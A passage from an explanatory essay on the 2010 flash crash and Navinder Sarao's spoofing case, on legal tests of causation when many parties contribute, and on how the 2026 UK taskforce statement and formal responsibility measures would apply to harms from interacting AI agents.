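According to the criminal complaint, which BrokeAndBroker reproduces in part, Sarao switched the program on at 12:17 p.m. Eastern time on the day of the crash and left it running for almost two and a half hours, unusually long for him. It began with five sell orders of 600 contracts each, and he added a sixth at about 2:13, for a total of 3,600 contracts. His orders made up 20 to 29 percent of the sell side of the order book. The price fell by 3.61 percent, and by the end his orders nearly equaled the whole buy side.

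These percentages exaggerate Sarao's share of all the orders in the market. The indictment defines the order book as the ten best prices on each side, although many more orders could lie beyond them. His 3,600 contracts were worth about $200 million, less than 8 percent of the $2.65 billion of standing buy orders at 2:30, so they could have equaled the buy side only if prosecutors counted just the orders at those ten prices. The percentages are still a fair measure of how far he could mislead other traders, who saw only those orders.

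The timing fits poorly with the government's case. Sarao cancelled the layered orders at 2:40:12, and the E-mini's steep fall began at about 2:41. By the CFTC's own account, the price typically recovered once he switched the program off, but on 6 May it collapsed.

Sarao was also placing orders by hand. Between 1:33 and 2:45 p.m. he entered 135 sell orders of either 188 or 289 contracts, totaling 32,046 contracts, and cancelled 132 of the orders before they traded. These orders mean that he was still in the market during the fall, but probably only to a small extent. On the twelve days that the CFTC studied, he typically cancelled such orders within two seconds. At that rate, if he placed the 135 orders one after another, they would have been visible for about four and a half of the seventy-two minutes. The complaint does not specify how many he placed after 2:40.

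The government could still argue that the orders did their harm before 2:40. Two hours of apparent selling pressure may have discouraged buyers, leaving few when the mutual fund's program and the high-frequency traders needed them. This theory could be true even though the orders were gone by the time the price fell, but it is much harder to test.

### Did his orders cause the crash?

The CFTC's expert, Terrence Hendershott of the University of California, Berkeley, analyzed Sarao's trading data and concluded that the layering program had contributed to the crash on 6 May. He found that the price typically fell while the program ran. His evidence about ordinary days is fairly persuasive, but the effects were small. Sarao and the CFTC later agreed that the price dropped on average by more than one step, or about 0.02 percent, during the program's usual run of about seven minutes. On 6 May,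 the E-mini fell by roughly 135 steps between 2:41 and 2:44.

Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin tested the claim on the order book that they had rebuilt. Before the crash, sell orders outnumbered buy orders only at prices some distance from the market, which fits Sarao's technique. They then measured how order imbalances related to price changes over the next five seconds, using 34 trading days from 2010 and 2011. An extra 2,400 sell orders at the price levels Sarao used were associated with a fall of at most 0.0135 basis points (hundredths of a percent), and even that association was statistically significant only if the sample included 6 May. The E-mini fell about 500 basis points in the minutes before CME's pause.

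Sarao's orders stood for hours, so the five-second effect could have accumulated. If it had recurred in every five-second interval from 12:17 to 2:40 and grown in proportion to the size of his orders, it would have added up to about 0.3 percent. The actual fall over those hours was 3.61 percent.

In their broadest test, which covered all ten price levels, the three researchers found an effect similar in size and direction to Hendershott's. They disagreed with him about whether it could be distinguished from chance and about what a correlation on 6 May would prove. Sarao liked volatile markets, and in a 2012 email that prosecutors quoted, he wrote that he had made most of his fortune in no more than twenty days' trading. If a trader runs a program most heavily on volatile days, it will appear to cause the volatility even if it doesn't.

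From this evidence, the researchers concluded that the crash would probably have happened without Sarao. They argued that even if he was a but-for cause, neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen the crash.

The data support the conclusion about causation better than the one about foreseeability. Sarao wanted the price to fall, so a court could decide that he had foreseen the kind of harm and misjudged only its size. The researchers also conceded a limit to their conclusion about causation. If some programs were watching for imbalances far from the market price, and other traders left as a result, nobody could now disprove that Sarao had set this off.

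On 4 May Sarao ran the program 31 times, for three hours and twenty minutes in all, and no crash followed. The comparison is rough, but it shows that his orders alone were not enough to cause one. Eric Hunsader of Nanex, who disagreed with the regulators about most things, told Gandel that Sarao was "a pinch of salt" if the crash was a cake. FindKnowDo's *CFTC Proposes Consent Order to Resolve Price Manipulation and Spoofing Case* includes the objection that such conduct did not cause the crash because it was habitual. That goes too far, because conduct that is usually harmless can still do harm in different market conditions.

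### What the law needed to prove

No court had to settle the dispute. At the extradition hearing, the American government said that every charge required intent, whether to deceive other traders, to influence the price or, for spoofing, to cancel the orders before anyone could trade against them. A trader commits spoofing by placing an order with that intent, even if the price never moves. Purdy allowed the extradition after deciding that the alleged conduct would also be criminal in England, where the comparable offenses concerned false representations and misleading impressions. He remarked in passing that the crash could not "on any view be laid wholly or mostly at Navinder Sarao's door."

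Sarao reached Chicago in November 2016 and pleaded guilty two days later to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016), the spoofing count covered five sell orders he placed on 10 March 2014, nearly four years after the crash. The wire fraud count covered a scheme that lasted from 2009 to 2014. The agreed facts include his heavy use of the program on 6 May 2010, but the description of those orders does not mention a crash.

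The CFTC's claims against Sarao himself ended the same month with the *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2016) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois. The order records four kinds of violation, only two of which extend back to the day of the crash.

| Violation | What it required | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Ability and intent to influence the price, and an artificial price that he caused | From April 2010 |
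| Attempted manipulation | Intent to influence the price, and an act toward it | From April 2010 |
| Spoofing | Orders placed with intent to cancel them before execution | From 16 July 2011 |
| Manipulative device | A deceptive scheme, intentional or reckless | From 15 August 2011 |

Of the four, only manipulation required proof of an effect on prices, and the effect could be small and brief. Sarao admitted causing artificial prices at several moments on 6 May. On the crash itself, the parties agreed that he "contributed to an extreme order book imbalance." They then cited the preliminary report of May 2010, in which the staffs had linked an imbalance to the loss of liquidity, and that loss to the crash. The size of the contribution at each step is not stated. The wording also carries less weight than a finding after a trial, because Sarao agreed to it as part of a settlement that barred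 him from publicly denying it.

The crash had little effect on the amount he had to pay. The order required him to give up $12,871,587, his gains from spoofing over the whole period, and to pay a penalty of exactly twice that, for a total of $38.6 million. The calculation did not include other investors' losses on 6 May. His net profit that day was about $879,000, almost the same as the $877,000 he had made on 4 May. The lawsuit continued against his company until January 2017, when a default judgment made it liable for the same sum, according to Law360's *U.S. Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Nav Sarao Futures Limited PLC*. Other people could sue him, but his admissions were binding only in bankruptcy and in proceedings involving the CFTC. A private investor would still have had to prove that his orders caused the loss.

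Navinder Sarao faced 78 to 97 months in prison under sentencing guidelines, according to BloombergQuint's *Flash Crash Culprit Seen as Childlike Gamer Not Fit for Prison*. On 28 January 2020, Judge Virginia Kendall sentenced him to the four months he had already spent in a London jail and a year of home detention. Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* reports that prosecutors had asked for leniency, citing his diagnosis of Asperger's syndrome and his help with other spoofing cases. Kendall told him he had contributed to "abusing the integrity of the market."

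### Two crashes without a culprit

On 15 October 2014, the yield on ten-year US Treasury notes fell by about 0.16 percentage points and rose back between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m., with no news to explain it. Staff from the Treasury, the Federal Reserve Board, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the SEC and the CFTC published a joint report the following July and found no single cause. They used transaction records from the main electronic platforms for Treasury notes and futures, and grouped the trading firms by type, much as Kirilenko and colleagues had grouped accounts by behavior. Automated firms trading with their own money accounted for more than half of the volume in those twelve minutes. The supply of standing orders had shrunk before the sharpest move.

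Their report led to better records rather than charges. They recommended further study and closer monitoring, and since July 2017 American brokers have had to report their Treasury trades to FINRA, the industry's regulator. Finding no single cause does not rule out misconduct. The staffs had not named a culprit in 2010 either, even though they already held data that included Sarao's orders.

Sterling fell by about 9 percent against the dollar shortly after midnight London time on 7 October 2016, and recovered much of the loss within minutes. The Bank for International Settlements, an organization of central banks, published a report on the fall in January 2017. Currency trading takes place on many platforms and in private deals between banks, so the investigators had no equivalent of CME's record of every order. They combined data from trading platforms with accounts from market participants,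 and concluded that several factors had coincided. Few people were trading at that hour, and some of those on duty had less experience of when to use particular algorithms. Banks that had sold currency options also needed to sell more sterling as it fell.

CME's automatic pause, which the staffs of the American regulators had praised in 2010, appears to have made the fall in sterling worse. It stopped trading in sterling futures while the much larger currency market stayed open, and some firms that used the futures price as a reference withdrew from that market. The pause had worked as designed, and no regulator brought charges against anyone for causing the fall.

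## How courts decide causation when many parties contributed

Regulators could punish Navinder Sarao without proving that he caused the flash crash. An investor who wanted compensation for that day's losses would have had to prove that some defendant caused them, and a court would have started with the but-for test. The test is simple to apply when one careless act leads to one injury, but when many parties contributed, it can lead a court to conclude that none of them caused the harm or that all of them did.

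The but-for test, which asks whether the harm would have happened without a party's act, clears everyone when each act was enough to cause the harm by itself. In *Kingston v. Chicago & North Western Railway*, a 1927 Wisconsin case, a locomotive started one fire and an unknown person apparently started another. The fires merged and burned Kingston's property, though either fire alone would have destroyed it. The railway and the unknown person could each truthfully say that their own fire had made no difference. The court held the railway liable for all the damage, but suggested that it would not have been liable if it had shown that the other fire began naturally.

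Under the but-for test, everyone whose act was necessary for the harm is a cause of it. The textbook's price could not have reached $23.7 million without both booksellers' programs, but the same is true of Amazon's website and Peter Lawrence, who wrote the book. Courts narrow this list by asking who breached a duty and whose breach was closely enough connected to the harm.

### Taking the large sale out of the flash crash

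In the thirteen minutes before 2:45 p.m. on 6 May 2010, fundamental sellers sold about 30,000 more E-mini contracts than fundamental buyers bought. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reported that the mutual fund's algorithm made about 35,000 of the sales. Without those sales, fundamental buyers would have wanted more contracts than fundamental sellers were offering, so the algorithm's selling looks like a but-for cause of the crash.

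Because the fund group had every right to sell, a court hearing a negligence claim would ask what would have happened if it had sold with reasonable care, rather than if it had not sold at all. The court could use the group's slower sale of the previous year as a model, which is described in the staff findings that *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) reproduces. That sale averaged at most 250 contracts a minute, or 3,250 in thirteen minutes.

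| Assumption | Net sales | Net purchases | Excess of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 80,000 | 50,000 | 30,000 |
| No large sale | 45,000 | 50,000 | −5,000 |
| Large sale at its earlier pace | 48,250 | 50,000 | −1,750 |
| No large sale, and a fifth of the buying disappears because the price has not fallen | 45,000 | 40,000 | 5,000 |
| Ten funds sell 3,500 each instead, and one of them drops out | 76,500 | 50,000 | 26,500 |

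With the slower sale, the excess still disappears, but only by 1,750 contracts. Bargain hunters attracted by the falling price would eliminate that margin if they accounted for just 3.5 percent of the buying. Other reactions would have had the opposite effect. Some of the remaining 45,000 contracts came from people who sold because the price was falling and might have held on if it had been steady. If they accounted for a fifth of that selling, then with no large sale at all, the excess would have returned only if bargain hunters made up more than 28 percent of the buying. The trading records do not include anybody's reasons, so they cannot show which effect was larger.

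Excess sales also don't necessarily cause a crash, because how far the price falls depends on what short-term traders do with the extra contracts. Those traders would have behaved differently if the sale had been different.

The last row of the table shows another problem. If ten funds had used the same algorithm to sell 3,500 contracts each, the market would have received the same orders. Yet removing one fund would leave most of the excess in place, so none of the ten would look like a but-for cause. One large seller is therefore easier to sue than ten small ones, even if the harm is identical. If many small AI agents had different owners, those owners would be similarly hard to sue.

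English law partly addresses claims that depend on what someone else would have done. In *Allied Maples v Simmons & Simmons* (1995), solicitors' negligent advice left a company exposed to old liabilities when it bought some businesses. The company could not prove that the seller would have agreed to better terms, but the Court of Appeal required only a substantial chance that it would have, with damages scaled to that chance. By analogy, an investor who proved a 40 percent chance that other traders would have supported the price might recover 40 percent of the loss. But the case involved one seller in a negotiation, so applying it to thousands of trading programs would be a large extension.

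### Acts that belong to a sufficient set

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré developed a test for cases like merged fires in *Causation in the Law* (1959). Richard Wright refined it in 1985 and named it the NESS test, for "necessary element of a sufficient set." Under this test, an act is a cause if it belonged to a set of conditions that were actually present and together enough to produce the harm, but would not have been enough without that act. In *Kingston*, the railway's fire, dry timber and wind formed such a set without the other fire.

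The same reasoning applies to the ten funds, whose contributions were smaller. Suppose, for illustration, that an excess of 10,000 contracts was enough to cause the crash. Without any of the funds, there is a shortage of 5,000. Adding four funds creates an excess of 9,000, which falls short of the threshold, and adding a fifth raises it to 12,500. Any five funds therefore complete a sufficient set, and each of those five is necessary to it. Since every fund belongs to some group of five, all ten are causes.

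The same reasoning applies to the eleven undercutters in the bookselling example, because bordeebook and any one of them were enough to keep the price climbing. But Wright also requires that the harm actually came about through the act. If it were clear from bordeebook's logs that its program had read only one undercutter's price, the other ten would not count as causes, just as a second fire would not if it burned out before it reached the house.

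The UK Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance* (2021), a dispute over insurance for businesses that closed during the Covid pandemic. The court imagined twenty people pushing a bus over a cliff when thirteen or fourteen would have been enough. No one person's push was necessary or sufficient to send the bus over, but the court thought it appropriate to call each person's involvement a cause.

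A weakness of NESS is that almost anyone can count as a cause. Someone who sold a single contract on 6 May probably belongs to some set that would have fallen one contract short without that sale. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, therefore excuses trivial contributions to a sufficient set. NESS has a more serious problem with agents that react to one another. The figure of 10,000 was invented, and there may be no fixed figure. Whether five funds are enough depends on how the other programs would respond to five, and the but-for test failed because of the same uncertainty.

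### Adding to the harm

Courts often ask whether the defendant contributed materially to the harm, meaning more than trivially, instead of asking what would have been enough to cause it. The leading case is *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956). John Wardlaw developed lung disease after years of breathing silica dust in a steel foundry. Much of the dust came from pneumatic hammers, and his employer had no practical way to extract it. Some came from grinders whose extraction system the employer had failed to keep clear. Wardlaw could not prove that he would have stayed healthy without the grinder dust. The House of Lords held that he didn't have to, because that dust had contributed materially to his disease.

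The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce added a discussion of this doctrine to the final version of its July 2026 statement on AI harms. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the taskforce said the doctrine applies when several parties each breached a duty and contributed to one harm, but no single contribution was necessary or sufficient to cause it. The taskforce saw "no reason in principle" why courts could not apply the doctrine to AI.

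*New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) reports the taskforce's example of two waste plants, one with a human staff and the other using an AI system, that negligently discharge equal amounts into a river and together push pollution over a threshold. As described, the example may not need the doctrine of material contribution. If the threshold is 100 units and each plant discharges 60, removing either plant's discharge would keep pollution below the threshold, so each is an ordinary but-for cause. The doctrine is useful if three plants each discharge 60 units, because removing any one discharge would still leave pollution above the threshold.

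Lawyers who have summarized the statement differ on a further condition. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, writes that the doctrine applies only if the damage would not have happened without the wrongdoers taken together. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) describes a harm that "would have occurred in any event," perhaps meaning only that the other wrongdoers would have caused it. The difference matters when careful parties could have done the damage without the careless ones. Suppose two negligent plants discharge 60 units each into a river that already receives 110 units lawfully. Neither plant is liable under Mandagere's condition, but both would be under a literal reading of *FutureProof*. Mandagere's condition is easier to justify if the damage depends only on crossing the threshold, because the lawful discharges alone would have crossed it. Markets and agent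 platforms may often be similar, with a few careless operators among many careful ones.

A claimant could probably show that the large sale of 6 May contributed more than trivially to the selling. The high-frequency traders are harder to classify because their early buying must have slowed the fall, but they then sold into a market with few buyers. Every particle of dust in Wardlaw's lungs made him worse, whereas one trading program's orders can reduce the harm at 2:35 and increase it at 2:44, so a court would have to decide over what period to judge the program's contribution. The firms that switched off their systems added no sales, so their withdrawal counts against them only if they had a duty to stay in the market.

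### When nobody can tell whose act did it

Under the material contribution test, the claimant must still prove that the defendant added something to the harm. Courts have occasionally relaxed this requirement, mostly when the claimant knew that some wrongdoer had caused the injury but could not prove which one.

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired shotguns toward a companion at the same moment, and a pellet hit him in the eye. The pellet was equally likely to have come from either gun, so he could not prove that either man had more likely than not fired the pellet. The California Supreme Court shifted the burden of proof, requiring each hunter to show that the pellet was not his. Neither could, so the court held both liable.

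Shifting the burden of proof, as the California court did in *Summers*, would help someone who lost money because one of two companies' AI agents sent a false instruction, if both companies had been careless and neither had kept a log. It would not help much with the flash crash, where the difficulty was how several acts combined rather than which one did the damage. It also works poorly when many companies could be responsible. Judith Sindell sued drug companies over DES, a hormone her mother had taken during pregnancy, but about 200 companies had made the drug and she could not find out which had supplied her mother. The court refused to shift the burden because the company responsible might not have been among those she sued.

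In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court let a woman sue makers of DES, a drug her mother had taken while pregnant, although she could not identify which company had made the pills. The companies she sued together had to have a substantial share of the market. Each would owe the same percentage of her damages as its share of the market, unless it proved that it could not have made the pills. This is fair on average because a company with 10 percent of sales presumably caused about 10 percent of the injuries. If every victim collects 10 percent of her damages from it, the company pays for about as much harm as it caused.

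Market-share liability depends on there being many victims with separate injuries, and on a product that was the same whoever made it. A market crash is a single event, so errors in a firm's share of liability can't even out over many similar cases. Agents also differ in their instructions and tools, even when they use the same underlying model. It is also unclear what their "market share" would be. Waddell & Reed's share of the selling was 1.3 percent or 44 percent, depending on which total is used, while high-frequency traders did 29 percent of the day's trading and kept hardly any of what they bought. Formal measures of causal share are meant to give a less arbitrary number.

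English courts faced a similar problem in *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002). Workers with mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, had breathed asbestos fibers while working for more than one careless employer. Medical experts could not determine which employer's fibers had started the disease. The House of Lords held each employer liable for having materially increased the risk.

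The *Fairchild* exception is narrow. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1988), a premature baby lost most of his sight after doctors gave him too much oxygen, but four other conditions could also have caused the damage. The House of Lords refused to treat the added risk as proof of causation, and it left that decision standing in *Fairchild*. Several copies of one AI model that make the same mistake would resemble the asbestos employers. A pricing agent, a stock-ordering agent and a credit agent that each raise the risk of a company's collapse in a different way would be closer to *Wilsher*. Most harm from trading or pricing agents is financial, but according to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, courts have not applied the *Fairchild* approach outside personal injury. The taskforce notes an argument that it should reach further.

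The defendants in these cases were careless, or at least accused of it. The hunters should not have fired toward their companion, and the employers should have protected their workers from asbestos. The judges thought it fairer for careless defendants to bear the uncertainty about who caused the harm than for a blameless injured person to bear it. An operator who took reasonable care with its agent can argue that it is no more at fault than the claimant, and relaxing the test of causation would not rebut that argument.

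### Missing records and repeated experiments

Sometimes the missing evidence once existed or should have existed. Mandagere reports that the taskforce distinguishes such gaps from uncertainty caused by the opacity of AI itself. If a defendant's own breach of duty left the gap, English courts can judge the claimant's evidence generously and the defendant's critically. They did so in *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), where an employer had never measured the noise to which it exposed a worker. The taskforce suggests that a developer who should have recorded an AI system's inputs but did not might be treated the same way.

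When several firms are involved, judging a firm's evidence harshly because its records are missing would sometimes help the claimant against the wrong firm. If one company's agent left no log, the claimant may need its missing messages to prove the part another company's agent played. The second company kept good records, so a court has no obvious reason to judge its evidence harshly.

The taskforce also expects experts to fill gaps by experiment. A&O Shearman mentions simulations that compare different inputs or guardrails. These suit AI agents better than the traders of 6 May 2010, because an expert can rerun a copy of an agent but cannot return an investor to the same situation. An agent may act differently each time, so the expert would run the simulation many times and count how often the harm occurs. Suppose it occurs in 400 of 1,000 runs with the defendant's agent present and in 100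 of 1,000 without it. If the agent never prevents the harm, then 300 of the 400 harmful runs, or 75 percent, happened because of it. That would meet the civil standard of more likely than not. English courts have sometimes reasoned this way about disease, when an exposure more than doubled the risk.

The experiment is only as reliable as its copies of the other agents. Those agents' operators may not be parties to the lawsuit, and a developer may have withdrawn the version that was running at the time. If the expert substitutes a newer model, the simulated agents may react differently from the originals.

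### Foreseeable harm and other agents' reactions

A claimant who proves factual causation must still show that the harm was not too remote. English law generally requires that the kind of harm was foreseeable, even if the way it happened was not. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers left paraffin lamps around an open manhole. A boy knocked one in, causing an unforeseeable explosion that burned him. The House of Lords allowed his claim because anyone could have foreseen that a child might burn himself on a lamp.

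In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) expects developers of AI agents to answer American negligence claims by saying that an injury was unforeseeable because the chain of events that led to it was novel, complex or obscure. He argues that accepting this defense would put responsibility in the wrong place. If his approach were applied to the flash crash, it would matter less that no one had predicted the exchange of contracts among sixteen accounts, and more whether a large seller should have expected a sharp fall in price. But Abungu is writing about personal injury, and courts are more cautious about financial losses that spread through a market.

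A defendant can also argue that someone else's later act broke the chain of causation. The English case *Scott v Shepherd* (1773) closely resembles the "hot potato" trading of 6 May. Shepherd threw a lighted firework into a covered market. It landed on a stall, and Willis threw it away to protect himself and the goods. It landed on another stall, whose owner, Ryal, did the same, and it exploded in Scott's face and blinded him in one eye. The court held Shepherd liable because a majority of the judges thought that Willis and Ryal had only been protecting themselves.

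The mutual fund differs from Shepherd because it had a legitimate reason to sell. But if a court found its selling method careless, the fund would struggle to escape liability by blaming the resales, since high-frequency traders normally resold quickly. On 6 May those traders were less innocent than Willis and Ryal, who had no choice about whether a firework landed in front of them. The trading firms had chosen to be in the market and had set their own limits on how much they would hold. Sarao wanted other programs to react to his orders, so he could not have called their reaction an independent event.

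Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) describes the taskforce's comparison with a knife manufacturer, who knows that criminals may misuse knives but is not generally liable when one does, because the criminal's independent decision breaks the chain of causation. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the taskforce would make an exception if the AI was obviously dangerous, or if the developer or deployer could and should have prevented the misuse.

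The taskforce reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about an AI system's own acts. It considers the developer, the deployer or both "highly likely" to be liable for harm from an AI acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Mandagere explains that the taskforce compares the AI to a child, whose deliberate acts do not usually break the chain of causation because a child's autonomy is limited. The comparison weakens as agents become more capable. There is still a practical reason to keep the result, since an AI system is not a legal person and nobody can sue it.

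When one company's agent provokes another's, this reasoning could leave both companies exposed to liability. The company whose agent acted first cannot easily treat the second agent as an independent criminal, because no person decided to react. The taskforce's conclusion applies directly to the second company, because it deployed an agent that acted autonomously. If an outsider deliberately planted the message that set off the second agent, the comparison with the knife manufacturer is relevant again.

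Much therefore depends on the exception for unforeseeable acts, which is hard to apply to interacting agents. According to A&O Shearman, the taskforce notes that multi-agent systems can behave in unintended and unpredictable ways, and accepts that courts may find it difficult to hold providers of highly autonomous systems liable without developing the existing law. Whether a harm was foreseeable depends on how broadly a court reads "acts of the kind in question". Almost every emergent harm is unforeseeable if the phrase means a particular sequence of messages between agents, but very few have been since the textbook incident, at least, if it means that agents left without limits may drive each other to extremes.

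### Supply chains and the taskforce's critics

Several companies may also help build and run a single agent. The taskforce distinguishes data providers, developers of foundation models (general-purpose models on which others build), application developers, hosting companies and users. According to Burges Salmon, the taskforce thinks careless users and developers of narrow applications are likely to be liable for foreseeable harm. A foundation model developer is in most circumstances unlikely to be liable for uses that were unforeseeable or insufficiently tested. A&O Shearman calls the application developer's position the "squeezed middle" because customers can sue the application developer, which may be unable to recover the loss from the model's developer.

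Some victims can avoid having to work out how each party in the chain contributed to the harm. A hospital has a duty to its patients that it cannot delegate, so an NHS trust may have to compensate a patient harmed by a fault in a diagnostic tool it bought, even if the trust took all reasonable care. It can then seek a contribution from the developer. People who lose money through strangers' trading or pricing agents will rarely be owed such a duty.

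The taskforce maintains that opacity makes causation no harder to prove for AI than in other difficult cases. Ashurst, commenting on the draft, thought causation might be the most difficult element in practice. Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting, told the Law Gazette that the "liability gap" in proving causation was more theoretical than real, since courts had found ways to decide hard cases such as those involving mesothelioma. He added that certainty might have to wait for decided cases. The mesothelioma cases are a weaker precedent for interacting agents than Lavy implies, because every employer in *Fairchild* had breached a duty and exposed the workers to the same substance, asbestos.

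A&O Shearman also doubts the comparison with knives, because misuse of an AI model could have far more serious and widespread consequences. It points to *Begum v Maran* (2021), in which the Court of Appeal found it arguable that a company involved in selling a ship for scrap owed a duty to a worker at the dangerous Bangladeshi yard where the ship was likely to end up. The court allowed the claim to go forward without deciding whether the company owed that duty.

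In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights is less confident about the existing law, calling it "patchy and confused" and warning that some people would be unable to get redress. The committee objected that powerful developers can pass liability on to deployers, who are often in a worse position to identify risks or prevent harm. Lavy starts from the deployer, on the ground that in most real examples the cause of harm is someone's decision to use AI or not to use it. Interacting agents involve many such decisions, all of which may have been reasonable.

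Lavy acknowledged to the Law Gazette that respondents to the taskforce's consultation had also raised the gap in liability when harm occurs without negligence. Strict product liability may eventually cover some of these cases. In its *Product liability* consultation, open until 14 January 2027, the Law Commission provisionally proposes counting software and AI systems as products. Claimants would then no longer need to prove carelessness, but under the current product liability rules they would still need to prove that a defect caused the damage. For an emergent harm, they would have to find a defect in at least one agent that did what its maker designed it to do.

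## How an agent's share of responsibility can be calculated

Courts' tests of causation mostly give yes-or-no answers. If ten funds each helped cause a crash, all ten count as causes under the NESS test, which does not distinguish a fund that almost caused the crash alone from one that barely mattered. Computer scientists and game theorists have developed formulas that give each agent a number for its responsibility. The formulas often give different numbers for the same agent, even in a case with only three agents where all the facts are known.

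Suppose three trading agents sell into one market, which crashes if total sales exceed 47 units. A sells 35, B sells 30 and C sells 15, so sales total 80 and the market crashes. Without A, sales would have been 45 and the market would have held. Without B they would have been 50, and without C 65, so the market would have crashed in either case. Under the but-for test, only A caused the crash, although A's 35 units could not have caused it alone.

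### Causes in a structural model

Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, explains a definition of "actual cause" that he developed with the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It starts from a structural causal model, which is a list of variables with an equation for each one that depends on the others. Here the variables are the three agents' sales and the crash, and one equation matters:

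crash = 1 if A + B + C > 47, and 0 otherwise

The equation works in one direction, from A's sales to the crash. An investigator can set A's sales to zero and work out whether the market still crashes, but cannot set the crash to zero and conclude that A would not have sold.

An act is an actual cause of a harm if it meets three conditions:

1. The act and the harm both happened.
2. There is some set of changes to the other variables under which the harm depends on the act. With those changes in place, the act must still be enough to produce the harm, even if the variables on the path between them keep the values they really had.
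3. The cause contains nothing superfluous. Dropping a match can be the cause of a forest fire, but dropping a match and sneezing cannot.

B is a cause under this definition. If C had sold nothing, sales would have been 65 with B and 35 without, so the crash would have depended on B. C is a cause for the same reason. If B had sold nothing, sales would have been 50 with C and 35 without.

The clause about the path deals with acts that come too late. Suppose the orders arrived in the sequence A, B, C, and the market crashed as soon as B's order took sales to 65. The simple model still counts C as a cause, because it has no variable for timing. Halpern discusses a similar case, in which Suzy's rock shatters a bottle just before Billy's rock gets there, and solves it by adding variables for whose rock hit the bottle. Here, the investigator can add a variable for whether C's order traded before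 the crash, which it did not. If the investigator holds that variable at its real value and removes B's order, C's order cannot produce the crash, so C is not a cause.

The answer therefore depends on the model. Halpern accepts this, and thinks people should argue over which model fits the world. But he restricts his account to models without feedback, in which no variable affects itself through others, and interacting agents produce a lot of feedback. The two booksellers' prices pushed each other up for weeks. An investigator could remove that loop by giving each day's price its own variable, because Tuesday's price cannot affect Monday's. This is manageable for two sellers who change their prices once a day, but a model of the flash crash would need new variables every few milliseconds for thousands of accounts.

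### Degrees of responsibility and blame

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turned the definition into a number. An act that is not a cause has a degree of responsibility of 0. Any other act has a degree of

1/(*k* + 1)

where *k* is the smallest number of other variables that would have to change to make the act decisive. A was already decisive, so *k* is 0 and its degree is 1. B becomes decisive if C stops selling, and C becomes decisive if B does. Each needs one change and has a degree of 1/2. In Chockler and Halpern's own example, a candidate wins an election 11–0. Each voter's degree is 1/6, because five others would have to switch before one vote could decide the result. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six has a degree of 1.

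The formula does not directly include how much each agent sold, which can produce odd results. For example, if an agent D joins the others and sells a single unit, and every agent must sell its full amount or nothing, D can never be decisive and its degree is 0.

But suppose A could have sold any amount up to 35. If A had sold 2, total sales would have been 48 with D's sale and 47 without it, so D would have decided whether the market crashed. Only A's sale has to change for this to happen, so D's degree of responsibility is 1/2, the same as B's, although B sold thirty times as much.

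Halpern notes the same problem with blocks of votes and suggests giving each variable a weight. An agent's degree of responsibility is then 1 divided by the sum of 1 and the total weight of the variables that have to change. But someone has to choose the weights. If weight is measured in units sold, B's degree in the three-agent case is 1/16 and C's is 1/31. If it is measured in blocks of 15 units, the degrees are 1/2 and 1/3.

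Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, because it depends on what an agent could know. An agent's degree of blame is its average degree of responsibility across the situations it considered possible before acting, weighted by how likely it thought each one was. Suppose C's operator thought that A and B were each as likely to sell as not:

| Who else sells | Total with C | C's degree of responsibility |
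|---|---|---|
| A and B | 80 | 1/2 |
| A only | 50 | 1 |
| B only | 45 | 0 |
| Nobody | 15 | 0 |

The average, which is C's blame, is 3/8. With the same beliefs about the others, B's blame is also 3/8 and A's is 3/4. If each operator had instead thought that each of the others had only a 10 percent chance of selling, A's blame would be 0.19 and B's and C's would be 0.095 each. All three sold and the market crashed, but their blame would total only 0.38 because each thought a crash was unlikely.

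A court might not accept those beliefs. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's degree of blame is 0 if it is calculated from what the doctor believed, but high if it is calculated from what the doctor would have believed after reading the medical literature. The formula works with either set of beliefs, so a lawyer still has to persuade the court to use one or the other. An operator who never asked what other programs were trading is in much the same position as the doctor.

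### Dividing one crash into shares

Degrees of responsibility do not add up to 1, so they cannot directly divide a loss. The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation, gives shares that add up to 1. If the agents sell one after another, each agent's share of the crash is the fraction of all possible sequences in which its sale takes the total past 47.

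| Order | Running total | Agent that passes 47 |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 35, 65, 80 | B |
| A, C, B | 35, 50, 80 | C |
| B, A, C | 30, 65, 80 | A |
| B, C, A | 30, 45, 80 | A |
| C, A, B | 15, 50, 80 | A |
| C, B, A | 15, 45, 80 | A |

A passes the threshold in four of the six orders, so its share is 2/3. B and C get 1/6 each. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) also first works out which groups are responsible, then divides the result among their members. It uses the Shapley value because that method is familiar and standard, which is a reasonable basis for mathematicians but not a legal argument. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists other proposals that use the Shapley value, including one built on structural causal models.

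| Measure | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| But-for cause | Yes | No | No | |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Blame, if each other agent is 50 percent likely to sell | 3/4 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 3/2 |
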